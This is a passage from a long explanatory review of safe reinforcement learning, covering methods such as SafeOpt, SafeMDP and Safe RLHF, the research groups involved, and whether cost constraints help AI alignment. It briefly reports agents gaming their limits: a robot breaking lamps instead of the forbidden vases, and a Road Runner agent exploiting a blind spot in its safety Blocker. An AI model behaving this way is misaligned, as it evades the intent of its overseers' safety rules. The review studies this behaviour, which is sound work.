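SafeOpt can't cross an unsafe region. If a treatment helps at low doses, harms at medium doses and works best at high doses, SafeOpt may never try the high ones. Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best setting it can reach through safe ones. They prove that, with high probability, it comes as close to that setting as desired in a finite number of trials, all of them safe.

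Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on random functions and on two sets of existing data, so the tests involved no new animals or patients. One set contained film ratings, and a recommendation counted as unsafe if the user had rated the film below the overall average. For a user who liked *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt's first four suggestions were all acceptable, while the fourth suggestion from an algorithm with no safety rule was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below that average. SafeOpt made unsafe choices very rarely on the film data. The other set came from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, where bad settings are often painful, and Sui and colleagues report that SafeOpt behaved similarly there.

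*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applies SafeOpt to a drone with four rotors. Each trial tests one set of controller parameters, and the seed is a set that already works. A trial is safe if the drone's performance stays above a minimum.

Choosing $L$ is difficult in practice. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* says that the smoothness assumption adds another critical setting, and that most such methods need to divide the possible choices into a grid. Sui and colleagues note that SafeOpt can work without $L$ if it applies the pessimistic estimate directly, as the rover did. Safety then depends entirely on the Gaussian process. Some popular variants take this approach, according to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024).

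### Getting there and back

SafeOpt can jump from any setting to any other, but a rover has to drive through the places in between. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause extended SafeOpt to this case. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, adds a state to its safe set only if the state passes the safety test and the agent can reach it from the existing set and return by a safe route. They assume that the agent knows exactly where each action leads, but not which moves are dangerous.

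They tested it on terrain data from Mars, as Moldovan and Abbeel had done, but with squares 1 m wide instead of 20 m. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, and the algorithm used a limit of 25° for safety. In 525 iterations it explored more than 80% of the ground that it could safely reach. Removing any part of the method made the results much worse:

- Without the requirement of a way back, the rover soon got stuck.
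- Without the safety test, it crossed the edge of a crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move.
- Without a preference for measurements that might enlarge the safe set, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

The experiment used much less caution than the proof requires. In both SafeOpt and SafeMDP, the pessimistic estimate is $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations below the mean, and the proofs set

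$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta),$$

where $B$ limits how irregular the function can be, $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ measurements can provide, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. After 100 measurements, with $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma_t$ as low as 1, this comes to more than 360 standard deviations. Turchetta and colleagues fixed $\beta_t$ at 2, which gives 1.4. They also had to tune the Gaussian process to get both safety and useful exploration. On Mars itself, the first sign of a bad choice could be a damaged rover.

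SafeMDP maps the safe area but doesn't try to earn reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Wachi and Sui (2020) added a second Gaussian process to predict the reward. Their algorithm collected more reward than SafeMDP on another piece of simulated Martian terrain, where SafeMDP collected only 34% as much as an agent that knew all the rewards and dangers in advance.

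A safe area can also shrink. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety*, Wachi, Kajino and Munawar (2018) studied dangers that change over time and can leave an agent with no safe action. Their agent plans ahead to keep as many safe states as possible in the worst case. They tested it in two simulations, one built on real lunar terrain data.

In all this work, the agent knows how it moves. Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2017. Their agent starts with a controller that is stable near a target, and uses a Gaussian process and a Lyapunov function to work out how far from the target it can go and still return.

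### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

When its expected cost is limited, an agent that doesn't know how costly a risky action is can assume the worst and take the action rarely, then take it more often as its estimate improves.

The robot with two routes shows how this works. Its slow route has no cost, its fast route has an expected cost of 5, and the limit is 1. Suppose the robot knows only a range for the cost of the fast route. It could plan with either end of the range:

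| Range for the cost | Fast trips if it assumes the lowest cost | True expected cost | Fast trips if it assumes the highest cost | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 100% | 5 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 3 to 7 | 33% | 1.67 | 14% | 0.71 |
| 4.5 to 5.5 | 22% | 1.11 | 18% | 0.91 |

Both plans approach the correct 20%, but only the pessimistic one stays within the limit on the way.

With reward, the robot should do the opposite and assume the best. If the slow route earns 4 and the fast one might earn anything from 2 to 12, a robot that expects 2 will always go slow and never learn that the fast route earns 10, while a robot that expects 12 will go fast as often as the cost limit permits.

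In 2022, Bura and colleagues combined these two attitudes in DOPE, short for "doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration". Methods of this kind aim for zero violations, meaning that, with high probability, the expected cost is within the limit in every episode. They need a safe policy to start with, like the robot's slow route. If both routes might have a cost of 10, the robot has no safe first trip. Vignola, Lee and colleagues note in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that such methods have strong guarantees for small problems but don't scale well to continuous ones.

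### Practising in an imagined world

For larger problems, a neural network can learn to predict what follows each action. The agent then practises in this *world model*, where a collision does no damage. Well-known examples are LAMBDA (As and colleagues, 2022) and SafeDreamer (Huang and colleagues, 2024).

A world model still has to learn from real data, and it can be wrong about situations that are rare in that data. LAMBDA addresses this by planning for the worst of several plausible models. Vignola and colleagues object that nobody can solve this worst-case problem exactly, so programs use approximations that lose the theoretical guarantee. They also list LAMBDA, SafeDreamer and CPO among the algorithms that ensure safety only once training has converged. Practice in a world model can therefore reduce the number of real accidents but not eliminate them.

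### Checking each policy on many models

Vignola and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, replaced the worst case with a random sample. Their program draws $M$ complete guesses at how the machine moves, $f^1,\dots,f^M$, from a Gaussian process. As real data come in, it trims each guess to the range that the data still allow. Before every episode, the agent solves

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_\pi\quad & J(\pi;\bar f) \\
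\text{subject to}\quad & J_C(\pi; f^m) \le d - \Delta \quad \text{for } m = 1,\dots,M, \\
& U(\pi) \ge u .
\end{aligned}
$$

The policy must maximize reward in the best-guess model $\bar f$ while keeping its cost at least $\Delta$ below the limit in every sampled model. $U$ is the total uncertainty the agent expects to encounter along its trajectory, so the last line requires each episode to be informative. Exploration ends when no safe policy meets that requirement.

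They prove that every episode's expected cost is within the limit with high probability. The proof assumes a known bound on the errors of the initial model, and at least one policy that would be safe, with room to spare, in every model within that bound. It also needs one of the samples to be almost identical to the real machine. If a random guess is close enough with probability $p$, having at least one such guess with 95% probability requires

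$$M \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-p)} .$$

For $p = 0.1$, $M$ is 29 samples. But $p$ is the product of the chances of a close match on each of the machine's state variables, so with four variables at 10% each, $p$ falls to 0.0001 and $M$ rises to about 30,000.

The match must also be very close. The margin $\Delta$ grows with the square of the episode's length because small errors add up. With 100 steps, a cost of at most 1 per step, one state variable and random disturbances of size 0.1, a margin of 1 is enough only if a sample is accurate to within 0.00001 everywhere.

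Vignola and colleagues call the number of samples they require a conservative worst case, and they used 30 in practice. They tested the method on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. It stayed within the limit throughout and ended with nearly the best possible return. The proof doesn't cover the shortcut used in these main tests, which draws a fresh prediction at every step. In a separate comparison, the version closest to the proof had no violations either.

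The agent broke the limit on both tasks when they applied it only to the best-guess model. Moldovan and Abbeel had warned of this with their ramp example, where averaging the possible worlds hid the danger.

### Learning from records alone

An agent that learns only from recorded data has to guess where the danger lies, unless the data include accidents that someone has already had.

The cart heading for a wall shows how such a guess can fail. Its brakes slow it by 2 m/s², so it needs 1 m to stop from 2 m/s and 2.25 m from 3 m/s. Suppose those two stops are the only recorded data, because a careful operator never drove faster than 3 m/s. A model that fits a straight line to them predicts a stopping distance of 6 m at 6 m/s, but the true distance is 9 m. A policy that relies on the model and brakes from 6 m/s when the wall is 7 m away will hit it at 2.8 m/s. Training makes such errors more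 dangerous because it favours whatever behaviour earns the most reward in the model, including behaviour that works only because the model is wrong.

More data from the same policy won't necessarily show whether a new policy is safe. A thousand recorded episodes without an accident show, with 95% confidence, that the accident rate is below about 0.3%, but only for the policy that produced them. A new policy may reach states that the old one avoided.

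The usual remedy is to keep the new policy close to the recorded behaviour. Vignola and colleagues do this by switching off their exploration requirement while the agent learns from records. They add that a designer could reverse the requirement, so that the agent has to avoid uncertain situations. Either choice makes the agent safer but limits how far it can improve on the operator.

### A race car and a wall of tyres

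Recorded data can also provide the safe start that the other methods need. Vignola and colleagues tried this on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target behind a barrier of tyres. They first used a safe but mediocre policy to record 25,000 steps, about seven minutes of driving at 60 steps per second. The agent learned from these records and then drove for 75 episodes, updating its model after each one.

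The experiment measured safety by the kinetic energy that the car lost in collisions and set a limit of 15 per episode, which allowed light contact with the tyres. On average over three runs, the agent improved on the recorded policy and stayed within the limit throughout. A version that used the average prediction instead of a pessimistic one lost more energy in collisions during training.

The car's 45 inputs, which included past measurements to compensate for delays, were too many for a Gaussian process. Vignola and colleagues instead used five neural networks and treated disagreement between their predictions as uncertainty. They acknowledge that their proof doesn't apply to this version. Networks trained on the same records may all make the same error, and their predictions will then agree even when the car is in danger.

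The experiment is still unusual, because most research on learned models and recorded data has stayed in simulation. People also had to reset the car after every episode. That is easy with a toy car, but a power station or a car in traffic can't be reset after a mistake.

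## Which other groups built the field, and how is it organised?

Researchers in Madrid, Haifa, Zurich, Toronto, Munich and Beijing, among other places, did much of the work on safe reinforcement learning outside Berkeley's CPO project and OpenAI. They came from several disciplines and still disagree about what counts as safe. Some control engineers rank CPO's limit on expected cost as the lowest of three levels of safety. But the groups have close ties, because people moved between them and wrote papers together.

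### Who worked where

| Place | Main people | Usual meaning of "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Carlos III University, Madrid | García, Fernández | Exploration does little damage |
| Technion, Haifa | Mannor, Tamar, Tessler, Dalal | Variance, cost or each action stays within a limit |
| DeepMind | Chow, Dalal's co-authors | Expected cost or each action stays within a limit |
| ETH Zurich | Krause | No unsafe trial, with high probability |
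| Toronto, later Munich | Schoellig | The machine is stable and respects its limits |
| Berkeley's control group | Tomlin | No failure, even under the worst expected disturbance |
| Technical University of Munich and Peking University | Gu, Knoll, Yaodong Yang | Expected total cost stays within a limit |
| Carnegie Mellon | Ding Zhao | The same, often learned from recorded data |

Javier García and Fernando Fernández were designing algorithms in Madrid before their 2015 survey. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* presents their method PI-SRL, which is meant to avoid or at least minimise the damage that exploration does to the learner or to anything else. It starts with a behaviour that is robust but not very good and improves it with experience. They tested it on parking a car, balancing a pole, hovering a helicopter and managing a business, where damage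 presumably meant lost money.

Researchers from the Technion contributed to both CPO and one of its Lagrangian rivals. In 2012, Aviv Tamar, Dotan Di Castro and Shie Mannor published a policy-gradient method that accounts for the variance of the return, an approach that Wachi and colleagues consider particularly useful in finance. Tamar then went to Berkeley and co-wrote CPO, while Mannor co-wrote the Lagrangian method, Reward Constrained Policy Optimization, with Chen Tessler and Daniel Mankowitz. Gal Dalal, also from the Technion, developed the safety layer with researchers at DeepMind. One of them, Cosmin Paduraru, later worked with Mankowitz on COptiDICE, a method that learns from recorded data under cost limits.

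Yinlam Chow moved from Stanford to DeepMind between his 2015 paper on the worst episodes and his 2018 paper on Lyapunov functions. Mohammad Ghavamzadeh co-wrote both.

At ETH Zurich, Andreas Krause leads a group that relies heavily on statistical models of what is still unknown. Krause, in *Safe and efficient exploration in reinforcement learning*, describes its methods as both safe and complete under certain regularity conditions. "Complete" means that they eventually find the best solution that the agent can reach safely. Several of his co-authors connect Zurich with other groups:

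- Yanan Sui, the first author of SafeOpt, was at Tsinghua University in Beijing by 2024. He has worked repeatedly with Akifumi Wachi, including on the 2024 survey.
- Joel Burdick co-wrote SafeOpt and also the work by Cheng and colleagues that put barrier functions around deep reinforcement learning.
- Angela Schoellig co-wrote the 2017 paper in which an agent uses a Lyapunov function to work out how far it can safely explore.

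Schoellig led the Toronto group behind *safe-control-gym* and has since moved to the Technical University of Munich. The tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists SiQi Zhou, another former member of the group, at Simon Fraser University in Canada. Melanie Zeilinger, one of the tutorial's lead authors, is now at ETH Zurich. She previously worked with Claire Tomlin on the drone that learned to fly near the ground without crashing.

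Munich has a separate group around Alois Knoll. Shangding Gu and Knoll wrote their 2022 review with Yaodong Yang and Long Yang of Peking University and with researchers from Tongji University, King's College London and University College London. Yaodong Yang's group then produced Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe. Jun Wang, the co-author from University College London, also worked on Sauté RL.

### Four ways to judge a result

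What a group means by safety depends largely on its discipline. The differences are roughly these:

| Discipline | Where people publish | What a good paper shows | Typical test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations research | Journals and books | How to find the exact optimum when the probabilities are known | Worn machines, stocks of goods, telephone networks |
| Control | IEEE journals, control conferences | A proof that the system stays safe under stated assumptions | Pendulums, carts, drones |
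| Machine learning | ICML, NeurIPS, ICLR | Better results on a benchmark, or a bound on regret | Simulated robots among obstacles |
| AI safety | Preprints, workshops, some conferences | A problem that matters, or a failure that others can reproduce | Grid worlds, video games |

The boundaries between these disciplines are loose. CPO appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference, with a theorem and robot experiments, but its constraints came from operations research. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the Safety Gym paper both circulated as preprints, and researchers in all these disciplines cited them.

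The choice of test problem affects which methods look good. A control engineer usually has equations for a pendulum, so asking for a proof seems reasonable. Nobody has equations for everything that could happen around a robot in a street, so methods that need them can't be tested there. Schoellig and colleagues say the debate over the relative benefits of the two approaches is growing. They want benchmarks to record how much data and prior knowledge each method used, along with its performance.

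### Is a limit on average cost a safety guarantee?

In 2019, Ray and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the constrained Markov decision process as the standard way to state safety requirements. Two years later, Schoellig's group in Toronto gave its usual form a low grade. *Safe Learning in Robotics* distinguishes three levels of safety:

- At level III, every constraint holds at every step.
- At level II, each constraint holds at every step with at least a chosen probability $p$.
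- At level I, the method only encourages the agent to respect the constraints. It may use a penalty, or it may limit the expected total cost.

CPO and the Lagrangian methods belong at level I. The Safety Gym limit of 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000 shows why. A robot could be unsafe on the same 25 steps of every episode, with complete certainty, and still meet the limit. On those steps its probability of being safe is zero, so it fails level II for any $p$. The reverse can't happen. A robot that is safe with probability 0.975 or more at every step has an expected cost of at most

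$$1{,}000 \times (1 - 0.975) = 25,$$

and therefore meets the limit too.

The ranking is fair in this respect, but level II is weaker than it sounds because a small risk at every step adds up over a long episode.

Level III looks much better, but proving it requires enough knowledge of the machine. *Safe Learning in Robotics* acknowledges that a guarantee can come only from the assumptions built into the problem. Schoellig and colleagues show the same trade-off in their 2026 overview. For reinforcement learning without a model, they list the required prior knowledge as "generally little" and the resulting guarantees as "none intrinsic". So the two sides disagree about safety partly because they start with different amounts of information. Their guarantees still aren't interchangeable, and "safe" in a paper's title can refer to any of the three levels.

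The survey by Wachi and colleagues shows that the two traditions differ widely in how often their algorithms have guarantees that apply during training. Their table of representative algorithms includes 18 that limit expected total cost and learn by trial and error, and only one of these, DOPE, has such a guarantee. Seven of eight algorithms for a fixed limit that must hold at every step have one.

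These figures need careful reading, because the table is a selection and its entries are all-or-nothing. CPO gets no credit for its loose bound on violations. Dalal's safety layer is listed as safe during training, although it first had to learn from random actions that sometimes ended in a violation.

The table also lists public code, which exists for all 12 algorithms without a safety guarantee but only two of the six with one. Wachi and colleagues say the easiest choice for a newcomer is an algorithm from one of the established libraries, which mostly contain methods for limits on total cost. People who choose for convenience are therefore more likely to use methods with weaker guarantees, whatever their application needs.

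Some researchers now combine the two approaches. Schoellig and colleagues trained an agent to swing up a pole on a cart while keeping the cart within part of its track. With a barrier-function filter, the agent stayed within the boundaries and earned high returns after fewer interactions than an agent without one. This is a small simulated example, but it contradicts the common assumption that safety always slows learning.

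### How surveys redrew the field

In 2015, García and Fernández covered almost any method that took risk into account. Explicit constraints were a small minority.

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) extended safe reinforcement learning towards control. It described the two traditions as attempts to solve one problem, in which a robot's dynamics, objective and constraints may each be partly unknown. The aim was a vocabulary both communities could use.

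The 2022 review by Gu and colleagues was broader still. It collected five definitions of safety, ranging from a dictionary definition to the requirement that an agent obey human desires, and included protection against deliberate attacks. It organised the field around five questions: how to find a safe policy, how much data that takes, what the applications are, which benchmarks to use and which challenges remain. Despite the range of definitions, its mathematics starts from the constrained Markov decision process.

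In 2024, Wachi and colleagues deliberately narrowed the subject to constraints and compared seven ways of writing them. They showed that problems in five of these forms can be converted into one of the other two, which are more general, or at least replaced by a stricter problem in that form. They mention limits on variance, the requirement to be able to return to the start, and rules in temporal logic only briefly, outside the main framework.

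One of the two general forms is a limit that must hold with certainty at each step but can change from step to step. The survey describes algorithms for this form as promising, but two of its three authors, Wachi and Xun Shen, had helped propose the form in 2023, so the recommendation is less independent than it looks. This overlap doesn't affect the mathematical relationships.

In 2026, Kushwaha and colleagues, from the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad and Meta, called the constrained Markov decision process the field's "prevalent formalism". Worst-case planning was one of the main branches of safe reinforcement learning in 2015, but they treat it as part of *robust reinforcement learning*, a neighbouring field that addresses a different problem. They also separate safe reinforcement learning from the question of whether the reward describes what people want.

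They also widen the field's scope, because three of their five open research problems concern several agents learning together, such as a swarm of drones. An action that is safe for one drone may be dangerous if its neighbour does the same, so giving each agent its own limit isn't always enough.

The surveys show a clear change, although they also reflect the interests of their authors, who come from different disciplines. Constraints were a small part of the subject in 2015, but later surveys take them for granted as its framework.

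### Meetings and money

The control community has had the most regular meetings. Since 2016, the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control has included invited sessions on learning-based control, which Schoellig and Zeilinger organise with Matthias Müller of Hannover and Sebastian Trimpe of Aachen. The field also has a dedicated conference, Learning for Dynamics and Control. According to its programme, the European Control Conference in Reykjavík in July 2026 was to include a workshop focused on methods with provable guarantees.

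Researchers who identify with safe reinforcement learning itself have run the Safe Reinforcement Learning Online Seminar since December 2022, with about an hour for each speaker. The seminar also draws on control theory. In *Safe RL Talk Invitation*, Josifovski, writing for the organisers from the Technical University of Munich, introduces SiQi Zhou as a speaker who combines control theory with machine learning.

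People from AI safety are more visible at a third kind of meeting. A workshop at the 2024 Reinforcement Learning Conference in Amherst, Massachusetts, covered theories of alignment, the design of safe agents and the monitoring of deployed systems (RL Safety Workshop, *Reinforcement Learning Safety Workshop (RLSW)*). Researchers from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley had a large part in organising it (CHAI, *Reinforcement Learning Safety Workshop (RLSW) @ RLC 2024*, 2024). The programme brought together safe exploration and the problem of giving an agent the right goals, two topics that Kushwaha and colleagues keep separate.

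Public money pays for much of the control work. In one paper, Schoellig and colleagues thank the German research ministry, the German Research Foundation, the Humboldt Foundation, the state of North Rhine-Westphalia and Canada's research council. They list no AI company, though this covers only one paper.

### How many papers are there?

*Safe Learning in Robotics* estimated in 2021 that the literature had grown from tens of publications to more than a thousand within a few years. It gives no counting method with the estimate, and the total depends heavily on whether one includes control papers that never use the words "reinforcement learning".

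Most of the systematic counts cover AI safety as a whole:

- *AI safety* (2020) searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work published from 1985 to 2019. Safe exploration was one of 11 search areas, next to such different subjects as privacy and AI policy.
- *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) found growing numbers of papers since 2016 and reports that a significant portion concern safe reinforcement learning. It bases this on the prominence of words such as "robust", "control", "agent" and "explore" in titles and abstracts. That is weak evidence, since "robust" is just as common in research on image classifiers.
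- *Global trends and governance insights in AI safety* counted papers in Scopus from 1995 to June 2025. About 82% of them came from the last five years.

The last figure means that researchers published more than four times as many papers in those five years as in the previous 25. AI safety as a whole grew rapidly, but safe reinforcement learning could have grown faster or more slowly.

Schoellig and colleagues count 182 papers from more than 100 institutions in the sessions at the Conference on Decision and Control. The organisers had an average of three sessions a year with about six papers each, so the total reflects the number of available places more than the amount of research. The sample is more useful for studying how often researchers share their code. Only 38 papers, or 21%, came with public code, which makes it hard for machine learning researchers to test the methods on their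 own benchmarks.

### Where the work is now, and who uses it

*Global trends and governance insights in AI safety* names the United States and the United Kingdom as the main contributors to AI safety research. Safe reinforcement learning research may be distributed differently across countries. The researchers behind its main software libraries are largely in Beijing and Pittsburgh, several of the leading control groups are in Germany and Switzerland, and the newest general survey comes mostly from Hyderabad. None of the counts separates safe reinforcement learning by country, so they don't show where most of the work was done in 2025 and 2026.

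Industrial use is also hard to measure, but it seems to lag well behind the research. Gu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most applications of reinforcement learning were simulations that ignored safety, and that real-world use still had a long way to go. A year earlier, *Safe Learning in Robotics* called conventional control "the bedrock of all current robot applications".

The 2026 tutorial describes more work on physical machines, including racing cars, drones and power electronics. These are mostly research demonstrations, and many use learning inside a conventional controller. In *model predictive control*, for example, a computer plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Because the planning can be slow, some researchers train a neural network to imitate it. They have run such networks on power converters, robots and production-grade control units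 for cars, although this doesn't mean that the software is in cars on the road.

Many engineers prefer to keep a familiar controller and let a learning algorithm adjust only a few of its settings. In a pole-balancing example, Schoellig and colleagues tuned a single setting this way and found a nearly optimal value after five trials, each with 30 seconds of data. An engineer can inspect one number before using it, but not the thousands of weights in a neural network.

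## Does constrained reinforcement learning help with AI alignment?

*Alignment* is the problem of making an AI system behave as its user intends. Constraints help with part of this problem. People must still define harm, but the algorithm can then find the penalty that keeps it within a limit. Since 2023, researchers have trained language models under limits on a measure of harm learned from people's judgements. This has reduced ordinary harmful answers, but a limit on average harm gives little protection against rare disasters.

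### Who decides what counts as a cost?

Critics' main objection is that constraints just move the alignment problem around. An ordinary agent can misbehave because its reward function looks right but leaves something out. A constrained agent typically needs a cost function as well, and the designer can get that wrong too. Ray and colleagues reported this objection when they proposed constraints as the field's standard.

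Suppose a cleaning robot can take a route past some vases for a reward of 10, a route past some lamps for 9, or a clear route for 4. It will break whatever it passes. The designer adds a constraint that allows no broken vases but forgets the lamps. The robot now goes past the lamps and breaks them instead. Because it breaks no vases, it satisfies the constraint, and no adjustment of the penalty for broken vases will correct it.

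Alignment researchers call this a "nearest unblocked strategy", where an agent barred from one harmful behaviour switches to the most similar one that the rule doesn't cover. The Road Runner agent did much the same when it found the corner of the screen where its Blocker failed to detect danger. In December 2019, Flo, a reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter, wondered whether more work on constraints would produce more concrete examples.

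Ray and colleagues replied that nobody has to write the cost function by hand, because the techniques that learn a reward function from human data can also learn a cost function. Much alignment research tries to avoid handwritten safety rules, because such rules tend to omit some unsafe behaviours and accidentally encourage others.

Ray and colleagues also thought it useful to separate the "do"s (reward) from the "don't"s (cost). A learning algorithm usually needs less data if it starts from an assumption that fits the problem, since it has fewer solutions to search. They regarded this split as such an assumption, and conjectured that it would make safety requirements easier to learn and that agents would meet them more robustly.

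Their last argument was that constraints carry over to new tasks better than reward functions do. A reward function for assembling widgets may be useless for assembling doodads, but a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building. This is plausible for the rule but less plausible for the program that detects violations. A network that recognises a collision from the sensors of a factory arm may not recognise one from the cameras of a car. Some prohibitions also depend on the task, since a rule against cutting people would stop a surgical robot from operating.

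Flo agreed that it wasn't obvious whether moving the burden of specification would help, but was somewhat optimistic because people often think in rough limits rather than exact trade-offs. This was all conjecture in 2019, and the Safety Gym experiments used handwritten costs.

### Learning the cost from people

In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University used learned costs to train a language model. Several of them also built Safety-Gymnasium. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT.

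Ranking answers on a single scale is awkward when helpfulness and safety conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer, so annotators have to decide for themselves how to weigh the two. Dai and colleagues collected separate judgements instead. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The language model gives three to six different answers to each prompt, which makes 3 to 15 pairs to compare.
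2. Crowdworkers label an answer safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then rank the answers in each pair twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
3. A *reward model* learns from the helpfulness rankings.
4. A *cost model* learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.
5. PPO trains the language model to increase reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, while the program adjusts $\lambda$ as in any Lagrangian method.

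Both models turn comparisons into scores. If $R(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that people find $y_1$ more helpful than $y_2$ is

$$\sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

A difference of 1 corresponds to a probability of 73%. Training chooses the scores that make the recorded rankings most likely.

The cost model needs something more. Rankings show which answer is worse, but adding 100 to every cost would leave them all unchanged, so they can't show whether a model is over a limit. Dai and colleagues therefore added the safety labels to the cost model's loss:

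$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l)\big)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_w C(x,y_w)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_l C(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Here $y_w$ is the more harmful answer of the pair, and $s$ is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The second part pushes the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. Under the model, an answer with a cost of 2 has an 88% chance of being harmful. When Dai and colleagues used an ordinary safety classifier's output as the cost, harmlessness improved much less.

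They first wrote down a strict requirement, $C(x,y)\le 0$ for every possible answer to every prompt. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee that, so they replaced it with a limit on the average:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] \le d .$$

This is the constrained problem from Safety Gym, with an answer in place of an episode.

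### How well did it work?

Dai and colleagues began with Alpaca-7B, a small model that often gave harmful answers, and ran the procedure three times. From the second round onwards, researchers also tried to provoke harmful answers and added the prompts that succeeded. By the crowdworkers' count, the share of harmful answers to the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. People also compared the first and last models directly. The last model's *Elo scores*, ratings calculated with a system from chess, were 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. By the usual formula, it would win about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

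That is a large improvement, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint, because each round also brought new prompts and human judgements. Two comparisons from the first round are more informative.

In one experiment, Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers rank the same answers by overall quality, then used PPO to train the model on those rankings. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than it had with separate judgements of the two qualities. In the other, they replaced the adjustable $\lambda$ with seven fixed penalties from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high penalties improved one quality but worsened the other. The moderate penalties of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the adjustable $\lambda$. GPT-4, not people, judged these comparisons, though its judgements of the main models had been close to those of human evaluators.

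The experiment is now mostly of historical interest as a test of language models. Alpaca-7B is tiny by current standards, and the study covered only single questions and answers, not long conversations or tool use.

### Which of the 2019 replies have researchers tested?

A program can learn costs from people, but with a substantial error rate. A cost model trained on data from all three rounds matched 85.83% of the safety labels and 70.44% of the harmlessness rankings. The safety figure had been 95.62% in the first round, and it may have fallen because the later prompts were designed to be difficult.

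Those errors bring back part of the original objection. Training favours any harmful answer that the cost model misclassifies as safe, much as the robot favoured the route past the lamps. The designer no longer writes the cost by hand, but somebody still chooses the 14 categories and crowdworkers still interpret them. Dai and colleagues also warn that somebody could reverse the objective and use their published data to train a harmful model.

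Wachi and colleagues think stating constraints in ordinary language, which is easier for the public to understand, is promising. That would help people write the constraints, but a model would still have to interpret them correctly.

Moderate evidence supports separating "do" from "don't". Annotators agreed with one another on 69.00% of helpfulness judgements and 66.53% of safety judgements, but on only 61.65% of overall rankings. When researchers inspected a tenth of the work, they approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but less than 80% of the combined ones. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced the annotation method, also found no significant correlation between an answer's helpfulness score and its safety label, so one can't substitute for the other. These results suggest that people find the separate questions easier to answer. They don't test the stronger conjecture that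 an agent needs less data to learn the two parts separately.

The argument about new tasks remains largely untested in this work. A direct test would apply the cost model from one task unchanged to another and compare it with a transferred reward model. Dai and colleagues instead trained new cost models as the prompts changed. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the procedure to models that handle images as well as text, which is evidence that the training method transfers but not that a learned prohibition does.

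### Other ways to enforce the limit

Safe RLHF-V keeps the Lagrangian approach but updates the logarithm of the multiplier:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C ,$$

where $J_C$ is a moving average of the measured cost relative to the limit. The multiplier can then never become negative. But its speed depends on its current size. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $J_C = 1$, a multiplier of 10 grows to 27 in one update, while a multiplier of 0.1 grows by only 1%. If the penalty has shrunk during a long safe period, it may therefore react slowly when the model learns a new kind of harmful answer. Achiam and colleagues had a similar worry about Lagrangian methods in 2017. The moving average reduces noise but adds further delay.

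Others avoid reinforcement learning. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) builds on a technique that trains a language model directly on people's comparisons of responses. SafeDPO (Kim and colleagues, 2025) handles the safety-constrained problem with supervised learning, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) notes. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. A large enough fixed penalty can work if it applies only to the excess over the limit, as in P3O.

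*Safe Inference-Time Alignment* presents a method called LARA, which leaves the language model's weights alone and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model is producing an answer. The mathematics of RLHF suggests why this is possible. Training usually includes a charge of $\beta$ per unit of KL divergence from the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, to stop the new model from drifting too far. With that charge, the best policy for a given $\lambda$ is

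$$\pi(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

So the ideal new model is the old one with its answers reweighted. Suppose that the old model gives a detailed harmful answer and a refusal equally often. The harmful answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, the refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1, and $\beta$ is 1:

| $\lambda$ | Share of harmful answers | Average cost |
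|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 12% | −0.76 |

An operator could move between these rows without retraining. A real language model has too many possible answers to reweight them all, so any practical method has to approximate the reweighting.

### Rare disasters

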